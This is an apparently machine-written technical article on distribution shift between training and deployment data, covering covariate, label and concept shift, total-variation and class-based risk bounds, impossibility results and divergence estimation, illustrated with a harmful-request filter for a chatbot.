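# Covariate shift, label shift and robust learning: how the gap between training and deployment data affects test risk

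## Training data, deployment data and the ways they differ

Distribution shift (or dataset shift) is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is used on. The setting here is supervised learning, in which a developer fits a model to examples that each pair an input x (a photograph, a blood test, a message) with a label y (cat, ill, harmful). The training examples come from one probability distribution over such pairs, the training distribution P, and the examples in use come from another, the deployment distribution Q. The standard guarantees of machine learning assume that P and Q are the same. When they differ, a model that did well in testing can do much worse in use, and the practical problem is to find out how much worse, preferably before anyone relies on the model.

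A loss function measures how bad a single prediction is. The simplest is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A model's risk on a distribution is its expected loss there, written R_P or R_Q, and with 0-1 loss this is the error rate. Developers can't compute R_P exactly because they don't have the whole distribution, so they choose the model with the lowest average loss on the training sample. This method is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). The lowest achievable risk depends on the class of models the developer searches, such as all neural networks of a given architecture. Excess risk is a model's risk minus the lowest risk that any model in the class attains on the same distribution. An error rate of 5% may be close to the best possible when the labels are noisy, but it is poor if another model in the class gets 1%.

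### A filter for harmful requests

Suppose a developer trains a filter to flag harmful requests to a chatbot. Harmful requests are rare, so the developer assembles a training set in which they make up half. In real traffic they make up 1%. The filter misses 2% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 8% of harmless ones, and those two rates are the same in both places. Its error rates are then

R_P = 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.05

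R_Q = 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.0794

The error rises from 5% to 7.94%, although the filter itself has not changed, because it makes errors more often on harmless requests and these are now nearly all of the data. The share of flags that are correct changes much more, falling from about 92% on the training data to about 11% in traffic. Out of 10,000 requests in traffic, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 98 of them, but it also flags 792 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 98 of its 890 flags are correct.

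The shift also changes which model is best. A filter that never flags anything has an error of 50% on P and 1% on Q, so if the class contains that filter, the trained one has an excess risk on Q of at least 6.94 percentage points. The error rate is a crude measure for this job because 0-1 loss counts a missed request and a false alarm as equally bad. By that measure, the trained filter does worse on Q than one nobody would deploy.

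Real filters come close to these figures. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several safety classifiers on 3,000 randomly sampled prompts from Polish users. Llama Guard 3 8B, a multilingual filter, flagged 10.8% of the prompts, and 13.6% of its flags were correct. Their own filter was trained on data that was about 45% harmful by design, yet 78% of the smaller version's flags were correct because it wrongly flagged only 0.63% of the prompts. Most of a filter's flags can therefore be correct even after training on balanced data, provided that false alarms are rare compared with harmful requests. The comparison is rough because annotators judged each filter by its own definition of harm. They also checked only prompts that at least one filter had flagged, so the number of harmful prompts each filter missed is unknown.

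Test sets can mislead in the same way. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, evaluated another Polish filter on a benchmark in which 97% of the prompts concern crime. A classifier that flags every input for crime and nothing else scores 0.910 on this benchmark's micro F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful content caught. When they fitted the filter's thresholds on the benchmark, the filter also flagged every safe input for crime.

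### Held-out error

Developers usually estimate a model's risk on examples held back from training. Those examples come from P, so they give an estimate of R_P. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that this estimate is no longer valid for the deployment data once the distribution has shifted. Using more held-out data only makes the estimate of R_P more precise.

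The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example, in which the distribution of cat and dog photographs stays the same but all the labels are swapped. A classifier with 5% error on the training distribution P then has 95% error on the deployment distribution Q. Neither held-out data from P nor unlabelled photographs from Q could reveal the change. Such a swap is unrealistic, but it shows that R_P is evidence about R_Q only under some assumption connecting P and Q, and that at least part of this assumption must come from outside the available data.

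### Covariate, label and concept shift

The usual assumptions concern which part of the distribution has changed. One can split the joint probability of an input and a label in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p stands for probabilities under P, and q will stand for the same quantities under Q.

In covariate shift, the input distribution changes from p(x) to q(x) while p(y | x) stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons of them. The pictures are different, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

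In label shift, p(y) changes to q(y) while p(x | y) stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, a larger share of a doctor's patients have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms as before. The request filter is also a case of label shift. The harmful share falls from 50% in training to 1% in deployment, but the 2% and 8% rates stay the same because harmful requests look the same in both settings, as do harmless ones.

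In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. For example, Americans in different regions have different names for a soft drink, so the correct label for the same bottle depends on where the speaker lives.

Causal knowledge can help in choosing between covariate shift and label shift. Covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) and the textbook both interpret the shifts this way. For example, label shift is a natural assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, and for filtering harmful requests because a harmful purpose presumably causes their wording. But the causal direction only makes label shift plausible and doesn't guarantee it. Górski and colleagues noticed that the harmful prompts in their benchmark were commands ("write how to..."), whereas most of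 their training texts were statements. The wording of harmful text had changed along with its frequency, and in such cases a filter's miss rate may not stay the same.

The definitions overlap because label shift also changes p(y | x), by Bayes' rule. In the filter example, the probability that a flagged request is harmful drops from 92% to 11%. To keep the terms apart, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reserves "concept shift" for cases in which p(x | y) changes as well. It ranks concept shift as the hardest kind because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. A model has to learn the new relation in a later round of training, possibly from new labelled examples.

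In the cartoon example, if P contains no cartoons, it does not determine the probability of a label given a cartoon, so the claim that this probability "stays the same" has no definite meaning. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that existing measures of concept shift become arbitrary in this situation, and proposes comparing the labels of training and deployment inputs that lie near each other. Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by defining covariate shift to require that every region of inputs that occurs in deployment also occurs in training.

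### Why unlabelled inputs do not settle the question

A developer often has many deployment inputs but no labels for them. In general, the developer cannot tell from the inputs alone which kind of shift has occurred, and the request filter example illustrates why.

Suppose the filter looks for certain phrases, which occur in 98% of harmful requests and 8% of harmless ones, and that the only information available about a request is whether it contains one. In the training data, 53% of requests contain a phrase. In traffic, the developer counts 8.9%. If this is label shift, the harmful share must have fallen to 1%, and the error is 7.94%. If it is covariate shift, a request with a phrase is still harmful with probability 0.49/0.53, about 92%, and a request without one is still harmful with probability 0.01/0.47, about 2%. Roughly 10% of traffic is then harmful, the error is 2.6%, and 92% of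 the flags are correct. The training data and the unlabelled traffic are identical in the two cases, so the developer needs labels from the traffic, or knowledge of how it arose, to tell whether the error has risen or fallen by about half.

Garg and colleagues prove that even someone with complete knowledge of P and the distribution of deployment inputs could work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift left a single possible q(y | x). A method that gives the right error under covariate shift can therefore give a wrong one under label shift, and vice versa. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) adds that when inputs and labels may both shift freely, the estimate can be arbitrarily bad even if the input distribution has not changed.

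Deployment inputs still provide some evidence. Under label shift, they must be a mixture of the harmful and harmless training inputs, so a new type of request that occurs in neither refutes the assumption. Covariate shift is harder to refute because it allows any distribution of inputs within the range that training covered. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of the two assumptions to their intuitive appeal and ease of computation, and cites criticism that neither is sufficient on its own for common tasks. Researchers have proposed wider assumptions that let inputs and labels shift together within limits, but these assumptions also have to come from outside the data.

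### Where the gap comes from

The kind of shift is separate from its cause. According to lecture notes on distribution shift from the University of Pennsylvania, changes over time, between environments and between groups of people can, for the most part, accompany any of the kinds above. Three causes are worth distinguishing in practice because they leave the developer with different things to work with.

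Training and deployment data can differ because the world has changed between them. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, describe a large American online shop that predicted which new customers would not buy again within a year. Its training data covered customers who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the shop, which had never offered more than 20% off, launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, and it then used the model on customers who arrived a year later. For a neural network, the AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random lost customer above a random returning one, fell from 0.729 to 0.676. Duan and colleagues diagnose both covariate shift and concept shift. The new customers had different features, and large discounts sent by email, once associated with losing a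 customer, had become associated with keeping one. They do not estimate how much each shift contributed to the drop, and their evidence for concept shift is only suggestive because it comes from comparing two separately trained models. Label shift alone could not have caused the drop, because AUROC does not depend on the proportions of the labels.

Training data may also differ from deployment data because of how the developer collected or generated it. The textbook describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the startup used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, diet or hormone levels, none of which would help with real patients. Another company added images from a game engine to the training data of a roadside detector. The engine had drawn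 every roadside with the same texture, so the detector learned the texture and failed in a real car. Some gaps are deliberate. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) resampled its training pairs to raise the harmful share from 3.6% to 20%. This resampling creates label shift, but it is comparatively harmless because the researchers know both proportions.

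Finally, an attacker may have altered the data. Spammers reword their messages when a filter catches the old ones, and an attacker with access to the training set can tamper with the training examples instead. Q is called benign when no attacker has altered its examples. Unlike natural changes in the data, an attacker's alterations depend on the model, and the attacker can change them again when the developer responds.

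### Two distances between distributions

To reason about the size of a shift one needs a measure of it. The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Total variation distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap. For distributions with densities p and q, it equals half the integral of |p − q|. Some sources, including the University of Pennsylvania lecture slides *Distribution Shift* (2024), leave out the half, so their values are twice as large.

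The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q. In Chen and Xia's formal definition, each way of pairing the mass of P with the mass of Q gives an average distance between paired points, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest of these averages.

Total variation distance depends only on how much probability mass moves, while Wasserstein distance also depends on how far it moves. Suppose P puts all its probability on the number 0 and Q puts all of it on 0.01. The event "the number is 0" has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01, since all the mass moves by that much. If Q were at 5 instead, the total variation distance would still be 1, but the Wasserstein distance would be 5. If Q kept 99% of the mass at 0 and put 1% at 100, the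 total variation distance would be 0.01 and the Wasserstein distance would be 1.

Neither the Wasserstein distance nor total variation gives the "true" size of the shift. If a thermometer starts reading 0.01 degrees too high, so that every reading changes from 0 to 0.01, a model may be unaffected, as the small Wasserstein distance suggests. But if the model's decision threshold lies between those two values, every prediction changes, and the risk under 0-1 loss can go from 0 to 1. A small Wasserstein distance ensures a small change in risk only when the loss varies slowly with the input. Total variation limits the change in risk without this condition, but at a distance of 1 the limit is uninformative. The Wasserstein distance also requires a way to measure how far apart two inputs are, which is easy for temperatures but much less obvious for requests to a chatbot.

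### Perturbed inputs

When an attacker can slightly modify each input, the quantity of interest is the robust risk rather than the average loss on unmodified inputs. Defining it requires specifying the allowed perturbations, such as changing each pixel of an image by at most ε or misspelling a few words of a request. The robust loss on an example is the largest loss that any allowed perturbation of its input can produce, with the label held fixed, and the robust risk is the expected robust loss over a distribution. Adversarial training minimizes the robust loss on the training examples. In practice, it alternates between searching for a perturbation of each example that makes the loss large and adjusting the model to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples.

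Even perturbations that nobody has optimized can degrade a filter's performance. Wróbel and colleagues applied 15 kinds of alteration to their test texts, such as swapped characters and changed spacing or accents, and the smaller filter's micro F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.638. Nearly all of the loss came from harmful content that the filter no longer caught. Its robust risk could well be higher than this result suggests, because the alterations were generic and an attacker would look for the ones that work. The researchers did not test sophisticated attacks. However, robust risk on P is still an expectation over P. Even if a request filter were trained against every misspelling, half of its training data would be harmful, while 99 in 100 requests in deployment would be harmless.

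## Bounding the change in risk with total variation distance

Suppose a developer knows a model's risk on the training distribution P and the total variation distance between P and the deployment distribution Q. If the loss on every example lies between 0 and M, these two numbers limit the risk on Q:

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ M × TV(P, Q)

With 0-1 loss, M is 1, so if the total variation distance is 0.03, a model with 5% error on P has between 2% and 8% error on Q. The inequality holds for any model and any kind of shift.

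### Proof and the case of equality

Write ℓ(z) for the model's loss on an example z = (x, y). The change in risk is

R_Q − R_P = ∫ ℓ(z) (q(z) − p(z)) dz

Let A be the set of examples that are more probable under Q than under P. Outside A the integrand is zero or negative, so leaving that part out can only make the integral larger. Inside A the loss is at most M. Therefore

R_Q − R_P ≤ M × (Q(A) − P(A)) = M × TV(P, Q)

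The last step holds because no event has a larger difference in probability than A. Swapping P and Q gives the same bound in the other direction.

Only two steps of the proof are inequalities. Both hold with equality, and the risk rises by the full M × TV, exactly when the loss is M on every example that has become more common and 0 on every example that has become rarer. With 0-1 loss, the model has to be wrong on all of the former and right on all of the latter.

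*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) and *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) define the distance without the factor of 1/2, so their versions of the inequality are correct but twice as loose.

The inequality also limits the excess risk. Let h_P be the model in the class with the lowest risk on P, and h_Q the one with the lowest risk on Q. Moving from P to Q can raise the risk of h_P by at most M × TV and lower the risk of h_Q by at most M × TV. Since h_P was at least as good as h_Q on P,

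R_Q(h_P) − R_Q(h_Q) ≤ 2M × TV(P, Q)

The factor of 2 is sometimes necessary. Suppose there are two types of request, equally common under P, and the class contains two models, each wrong on one type and right on the other. Both have 50% error on P, so training may return either. If the first type rises to 60% of requests under Q, the total variation distance is 0.1. The model that is wrong on the first type then has 60% error and the other has 40%, so if training returned the worse model, the excess risk is 20 points. The excess risk can never be more than M, so the bound is useless once the distance reaches 0.5.

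Training uses only a sample from P, so it doesn't find h_P exactly. *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions* (Feng and Tian, 2024) adds a term for this error, of order √(VC/n), where n is the number of training examples and VC is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the model class is. Collecting more training data from P shrinks this term but doesn't change the term for the shift.

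The inequality has two limitations. First, it requires a bounded loss, and cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is unbounded. If 1% of the probability moves to examples on which the loss is 1,000, the risk can rise by 10 even though the distance is only 0.01. Second, it concerns the average over all examples, so a small bound doesn't rule out complete failure on a rare group. Suppose 1% of the requests to a filter are harmful, and attackers reword them so that it misses them all. The distance between the old and the new traffic is at most 0.01, and the filter's error rises only from 7.94% to 8.92%.

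### From the joint distribution to inputs or labels

The distance in the inequality is between joint distributions of inputs and labels. Under covariate shift, both distributions have the same p(y | x), so |p(x, y) − q(x, y)| = |p(x) − q(x)| p(y | x). Summing over the labels removes the last factor, because the probabilities of the labels add up to 1. What remains is

TV(P, Q) = TV(P_X, Q_X)

where P_X and Q_X are the distributions of inputs alone. Under label shift the two distributions share p(x | y), and the same calculation with inputs and labels exchanged gives TV(P, Q) = TV(P_Y, Q_Y), the distance between the label proportions.

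Without such an assumption, the input distance is only a lower bound on the joint distance, since every event about inputs is also an event about input-label pairs. In the example where all cat and dog labels are swapped, the input distance is 0. If each photograph has one correct label, the joint distance is 1, which is large enough to allow the rise in error from 5% to 95%.

When both the inputs and the labels given inputs change, one can make the change in two steps. First change p(y | x) to q(y | x) while keeping the training inputs, then change the inputs. By the triangle inequality,

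TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P_X, Q_X) + average over x of TV(P_{Y|x}, Q_{Y|x})

where the average is over the training inputs. Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the same formula with an average over the deployment inputs, and one may use whichever is smaller. For deterministic labels the second term is the share of inputs whose label has changed, and the result is the bound that Feng and Tian prove for classification without label noise.

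The total can depend heavily on whether the change in labels is averaged over training or deployment inputs. One example is the request filter when its only input is whether a request contains a suspicious phrase. The share of requests with a phrase falls from 53% in training to 8.9% in deployment, so the input distance is 0.441. The probability that a request with a phrase is harmful falls from 92% to 11%. Adding the average change in labels to the input distance gives 0.88 if the average is over training inputs and 0.53 if it is over deployment inputs. The true joint distance is 0.49.

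### The bound applied to the filter

That value of 0.49 follows directly from label shift, because the harmful share falls from 50% to 1%. The bound therefore allows the filter's error to rise by 49 points, from 5% to 54%. It actually rises by 2.94 points:

R_Q − R_P = 0.49 × (0.08 − 0.02) = 0.0294

With two labels and pure label shift, the change in risk equals the total variation distance times the gap between the error rates on the two labels. For this filter the gap is 0.06, and the bound uses 1 instead. If the filter had equal error rates on both labels, its overall error would stay the same however far the harmful share fell.

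Some filters do reach the limit. One that flags everything goes from 50% error to 99%, and one that flags nothing goes from 50% to 1%. A bound that depends only on P and Q has to allow for both, so it isn't much use for a filter that is mostly right on both kinds of request. A developer who is confident of label shift doesn't need the bound, because they can estimate the filter's error rates on harmful and harmless requests from held-out training data, then calculate its overall error for any share of harmful requests.

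The same problem occurs outside label shift. Feng and Tian trace it to the proof step that replaces the set of examples the model gets wrong with the worst possible set. Mansour and colleagues call the bound uninformative in general because the distance can be large even when a model transfers well.

### A fixed model and a learning algorithm

The comparison so far has been between one model's risk on P and its risk on Q, regardless of how the developer obtained the model. How training on examples from Q would have changed the result is a separate question, and Mansour and colleagues also treat it separately. It matters to a developer who is deciding whether to collect deployment data or who suspects that someone has altered part of the training set.

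Write t for TV(P, Q). It is possible to draw examples in pairs, one from P and one from Q, so that the two are identical with probability 1 − t. If the developer draws n such pairs independently, all of them match with probability (1 − t)^n. In that case the algorithm receives the same training set twice and returns the same model (if it makes random choices, let it make the same ones). If even one pair differs, the two models may have nothing in common. When both are judged on the same distribution, the algorithm's expected risk can therefore change by at most

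M × (1 − (1 − t)^n)

For a distance of 0.01 and 0-1 loss, this bound is about 0.10 with 10 training examples, 0.63 with 100 and nearly 1 with 1,000. The guarantee gets weaker with more data because each additional example is another chance for a difference to enter the training set.

An algorithm can reach this limit. Let Q consist of 99% ordinary examples from P and 1% examples that carry a marker never found in P. Suppose the algorithm returns a model that is always wrong if the marker appears in its training data, and a perfect model otherwise. With 100 training examples, its expected error is 0 when it trains on P and 63% when it trains on Q. Nobody would write such an algorithm for a legitimate purpose, and most pairs of distributions at a distance of 0.01 are harder to tell apart than these two. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are also 0.01 apart,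 but the distributions of 100 tosses are only about 0.08 apart. Still, 0.63 is the smallest bound one can guarantee without knowing anything about the algorithm or about how P and Q differ.

The guarantee is much tighter if the algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes the model's loss on any test example by at most β. On average, n × t of the n pairs differ, so replacing those examples one at a time changes the expected risk by at most β × n × t. Algorithms that penalize complex models often have a β of about c/n for a constant c, which gives a limit of c × t regardless of the amount of data. If c = 2 and t = 0.01, the expected risk changes by at most 0.02.

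The constant c grows as the developer weakens the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to make c small may leave the model unable to fit the data. Some methods are not stable in this sense, such as a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, whose prediction can change completely when that example changes. The condition is also useless for 0-1 loss if the classifier always gives a definite answer, because the loss on one example can then change only by 0 or 1. It needs a loss that varies continuously, such as the hinge loss of support vector machines.

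### Distances that depend on the model class

Total variation covers every set of examples on which some conceivable model could be wrong, but a developer choosing among a limited class of models needs to consider fewer sets. This idea goes back to *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), which studied when a classifier from one distribution can be adapted for another. The 2010 paper gives the fuller version.

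Each pair of models h and h' in the class defines a set of inputs on which their predictions differ. The class-based distance d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any such set. It is never larger than the total variation distance between the input distributions, and unlike total variation, it can be estimated from samples when the class is not too rich. Ben-David and colleagues define the HΔH-divergence as twice d(P, Q) and then halve it in their bound.

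The class-based distance can be much smaller than the total variation distance. Suppose a thermometer reads correctly in training but 0.01 degrees too high in deployment, and the true temperature is equally likely to be 0.00, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98. Training readings are then all even hundredths and deployment readings are all odd ones, so the total variation distance is 1. Now suppose each rule in the class flags every reading at or above some threshold. Two such rules disagree only on the readings between their thresholds. The numbers of even and odd hundredths in that interval differ by at most one, and each reading has probability 1/50, so the class-based distance is 0.02.

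The resulting bound for 0-1 loss is

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + d(P, Q) + λ

where λ, the joint error, is the lowest value of R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) for any single model h* in the class. To prove it, note that if h is wrong on an example, then either h* is wrong too or h and h* disagree. So R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the probability under Q that the two disagree. Changing Q to P in that probability costs at most d(P, Q). Under P, the two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

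Suppose the rule is meant to flag true temperatures of at least 0.50. A threshold of 0.50 makes no errors on either set of readings, so λ is 0, and any rule without errors on P has at most 2% error on Q. A threshold of 0.49 reaches this limit. It makes no training errors, but in deployment it wrongly flags the reading 0.49, whose true temperature is 0.48.

If all the deployment labels are reversed, the inputs don't change, so d(P, Q) is still 0.02. But a rule that is perfect on P is now wrong on at least 98% of deployment readings. The bound reflects this increase only through the joint error λ, which rises from 0 to 0.98, and the inequality would be false without that term. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that if no model in the class does well on both distributions, training on P alone can't be expected to produce a good model for Q. Finding λ requires labels from Q, so a developer without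 them has to assume that it is small.

Enlarging the class can lower λ but raises d(P, Q). If the class contains every possible classifier, d(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the input distributions. Learning features whose distribution is the same in training and deployment brings d(P, Q) to 0 but may raise λ. In the filter example, a classifier that uses only such features flags the same share of requests in training and deployment. Half of the requests are harmful in one and 1% in the other, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.49. The phrase filter's inputs are not matched in this way, and its error rates add up to only 0.13.

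For the phrase filter itself, the class-based bound is worse than the total variation bound. If the class consists of the phrase filter, a filter that never flags and one that always does, then d(P, Q) is 0.441 and λ is 0.129. The bound on the phrase filter's error in traffic is therefore 0.05 + 0.441 + 0.129, or 62%, compared with 54% from total variation. The true error is 7.94%.

Mansour and colleagues extend the distance to other losses. Their discrepancy is the largest change, between P and Q, in the average loss of one model in the class when another model's predictions serve as the labels. For 0-1 loss it is the same as d(P, Q). The loss must be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, which excludes squared error even though Feng and Tian list it among the losses that qualify. (The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the two steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only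 2.)

Their bound replaces the joint error with the disagreement between the best models for the two distributions. For the model h_P it becomes

R_Q(h_P) − R_Q(h_Q) ≤ disc(P, Q) + disagreement between h_P and h_Q

We can measure the disagreement on either distribution. In the three-member class, h_P is the phrase filter and h_Q is the member that never flags anything, so they disagree on the 8.9% of traffic that contains a phrase. The excess risk is therefore at most 0.441 + 0.089 = 0.53. The total variation bound is 0.98, and the true excess risk is 0.069.

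The best bound depends on the case. Feng and Tian point out that when there is no shift and the best achievable error is 10%, the total variation bound gives 10%, while their class-based bounds allow up to 30% because they include that error three times. Mansour and colleagues' original bound also avoids the factor of 3 here. They consider their bound and the earlier class-based bound incomparable in general, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) repeats their finding that their bound can be tighter in some plausible scenarios.

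Mansour and colleagues also use the discrepancy to bound the effect of changing the training data for kernel methods with a penalty of strength α, including support vector machines and kernel ridge regression. They show that if one model is trained on the training sample and another on a deployment sample, their losses on any example differ by at most κσ√(disc/α). Here disc is the discrepancy between the two samples, σ is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the prediction, and κ limits the size of the kernel. If κ and σ are both 1, α is 0.1 and the discrepancy is 0.001, the bound is 0.1. Because of the square root, the discrepancy must fall to a quarter to halve the bound. The bound doesn't get worse as the number of examples grows. It requires the correct labelling function to be in the class and to be the same for both samples, though for squared error the paper gives a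 weaker version that allows the labelling functions to differ slightly.

### When learning without deployment labels is impossible

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) study how the training and deployment distributions must be related for a learner to succeed with labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs. Two of the assumptions they examine are a small distance between the input distributions and the existence of a classifier in the class with low error on both training and deployment data.

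The reversed thermometer shows that a small class-based distance is not sufficient. Assuming covariate shift as well doesn't rule out the reversed labels, because no reading occurs in both training and deployment.

A good joint classifier is not sufficient either. Suppose a developer trains a model on photographs of cats and dogs and uses it only on cartoons. The class contains one classifier that gives every photograph and cartoon its usual label, and another that does the same for photographs but swaps the two labels on cartoons. The usual labels are correct for photographs, but for cartoons either the usual or the swapped labels could be correct. In both cases λ is 0, because one of the two classifiers is perfect. The learner receives the same labelled photographs and unlabelled cartoons in both cases. Any prediction about a cartoon that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the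 learner's error on cartoons is at least 50% in at least one of them.

Even when learning is possible, it can take a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, while the number of labelled training examples stays at what is usual for the class. This is one of the few results here that supports collecting deployment inputs before labelling any of them.

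Models often work well in practice on data quite unlike their training data, which may seem hard to reconcile with the impossibility results. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) starts from this observation and replaces the assumption of a small distance with an assumption about feature maps, which are ways of summarizing an input. The learner has a set of these maps, and at least one must keep all the information needed to classify the training data as well as possible, place every deployment input close to some training input, and place inputs from P and Q close together only if they have the same best label. The learner then classifies a deployment input by the labels of its nearest neighbours among the summarized training examples. The original training and deployment inputs need not overlap, so total variation can be at its maximum.

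The difficulty is finding the right map. In their illustration, each input is a point in the plane, and the candidate maps are its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Only the vertical one carries over to deployment. If the horizontal coordinate classifies the training data poorly, labelled training data are enough to rule it out. If both coordinates work on the training data but the horizontal one places deployment points far from any training point, the learner also needs unlabelled deployment inputs to rule out the horizontal one. If both coordinates pass these tests but predict different labels, the learner needs labelled deployment examples to choose between them. A few may be enough, since the learner only has to choose a map, not learn the classifier from scratch. The guarantees hold in the limit of large samples.

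This reply is consistent with the impossibility results. In the cartoon example, it assumes that some known way of describing pictures, perhaps by the outlines of ears and muzzles, puts cartoon cats near photographed cats, which rules out the world with swapped names. This assumption is arguably more realistic than a small distance between raw images, but it too is about deployment labels, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' third case shows that a developer without those labels can't always tell which map satisfies it. Their work does establish that a large distance is a poor reason to expect failure, because the bounds limit how much the risk can change without predicting how much it will.

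### One bound for covariate and concept shift

The class-based bounds put most of the effect of a changed p(y | x) into the joint error, where it is mixed with the limitations of the class. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, give a bound with a separate term for each shift, and Chen and Xia's 2026 paper presents it in revised form:

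R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + a × S_cov + b × S_con

S_cov is essentially the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment inputs, with a small added term that makes the best pairing of inputs unique. S_con is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs. The factor b is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the label. The factor a is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the prediction, multiplied by the most that the prediction can change per unit change in the input.

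Within each pair of a training example and a deployment example, the loss differs by at most a times the distance between the inputs plus b times the distance between the labels. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound. The bound allows random labels and applies to regression as well as classification. It has no joint error term because the comparison of labels at paired inputs replaces it.

If a model's output changes by at most 5 per degree and the loss is the absolute error, the thermometer's shift of 0.01 degrees can raise the risk by at most 0.05. This ignores the small added term, and S_con is 0 because paired readings have the same label. The bound doesn't cover the error rate of a rule with a sharp threshold, because the rule's output jumps there. Even for smooth models, the factors can be large. For example, with cross-entropy loss and predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99,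 the loss can change by up to 100 per unit change in the prediction.

Chen and Xia tested the bound on data from a competition to predict the heat stability of enzymes. They trained a small neural network on 60 enzyme families and treated each of the other 120 as a separate deployment distribution. The estimated bound was generally just above the test error. They attribute the network's poor performance on new families to the large concept shift between families. On PACS, a set of 9,991 images in different styles, the bound was much looser, although it rose and fell with the test error during training. In simulations, as the shifts grew, the bound became tighter than an earlier one with separate terms for the two shifts.

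The estimate of S_con uses labelled examples from deployment, and a developer who has those can estimate R_Q directly. The bound is therefore more useful for working out why a model's error has risen, as in the enzyme data, than for predicting the error before any deployment labels exist.

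## Estimating the divergence from samples

The bounds above assume the distance between P and Q is known, but a developer has only samples. The deployment sample usually has no labels, so at best the developer can estimate the distance between the input distributions P_X and Q_X. This may be smaller than the distance between P and Q unless the shift is pure covariate shift.

### Why two samples don't determine the distance

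For continuous data, we can't estimate the total variation distance by treating each sample as a distribution that gives equal probability to every example in it and computing the distance between the two. Two samples of temperatures recorded to unlimited precision have no value in common, so the distance between them is 1 even if both come from the same distribution, no matter how much data we collect. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, point out that a sample of continuous data is at the maximum distance even from the distribution that produced it. They also cite a proof that for any method of estimating distributions from samples, there is a distribution on which the estimate is off by more than 0.25 for some event, however large the sample.

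Discrete data cause the same trouble when there are many features. Suppose 40 yes-or-no features describe each request, giving about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. In one case, P and Q are both uniform over all of them. In another, P is uniform over a randomly chosen half and Q over the other half, so the distance is 1. If the developer draws 1,000 requests from each distribution, the chance that any input occurs twice is about two in a million in either case. Without a repeat, the data are 2,000 different inputs with no pattern, so the developer cannot tell the two cases apart. Repeats become likely only at around a million requests from each distribution, and every two additional features double that number.

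An upper confidence bound is a number computed from the data that is at least as large as the true distance with, say, 95% probability. In the second world, where the true distance is 1, the bound would have to be 1 at least 95% of the time. The data look the same in the first world, so the bound would be 1 about as often there, although the true distance is 0. *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) proves more generally that, without assumptions about the distributions, every upper confidence bound on total variation is trivial, for any sample size and even in one dimension. The paper proposes a relaxed, "blurred" distance that allows useful upper bounds, but by the same theorem, a small blurred distance can't guarantee a small total variation distance. Lower bounds on total variation are possible without any relaxation.

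### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

To get a lower bound on the divergence, the developer mixes training and deployment inputs, marks each with its origin, and trains a classifier to predict the origin. This domain classifier is separate from the model whose risk is in question. The developer then measures the domain classifier's accuracy on held-out inputs.

Let A be the set of inputs that the domain classifier assigns to deployment. It is correct on a share Q(A) of deployment inputs and a share 1 − P(A) of training inputs. These two accuracies add up to 1 + Q(A) − P(A), and no event has a larger difference in probability than the total variation distance, so

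TV(P_X, Q_X) ≥ accuracy on training inputs + accuracy on deployment inputs − 1

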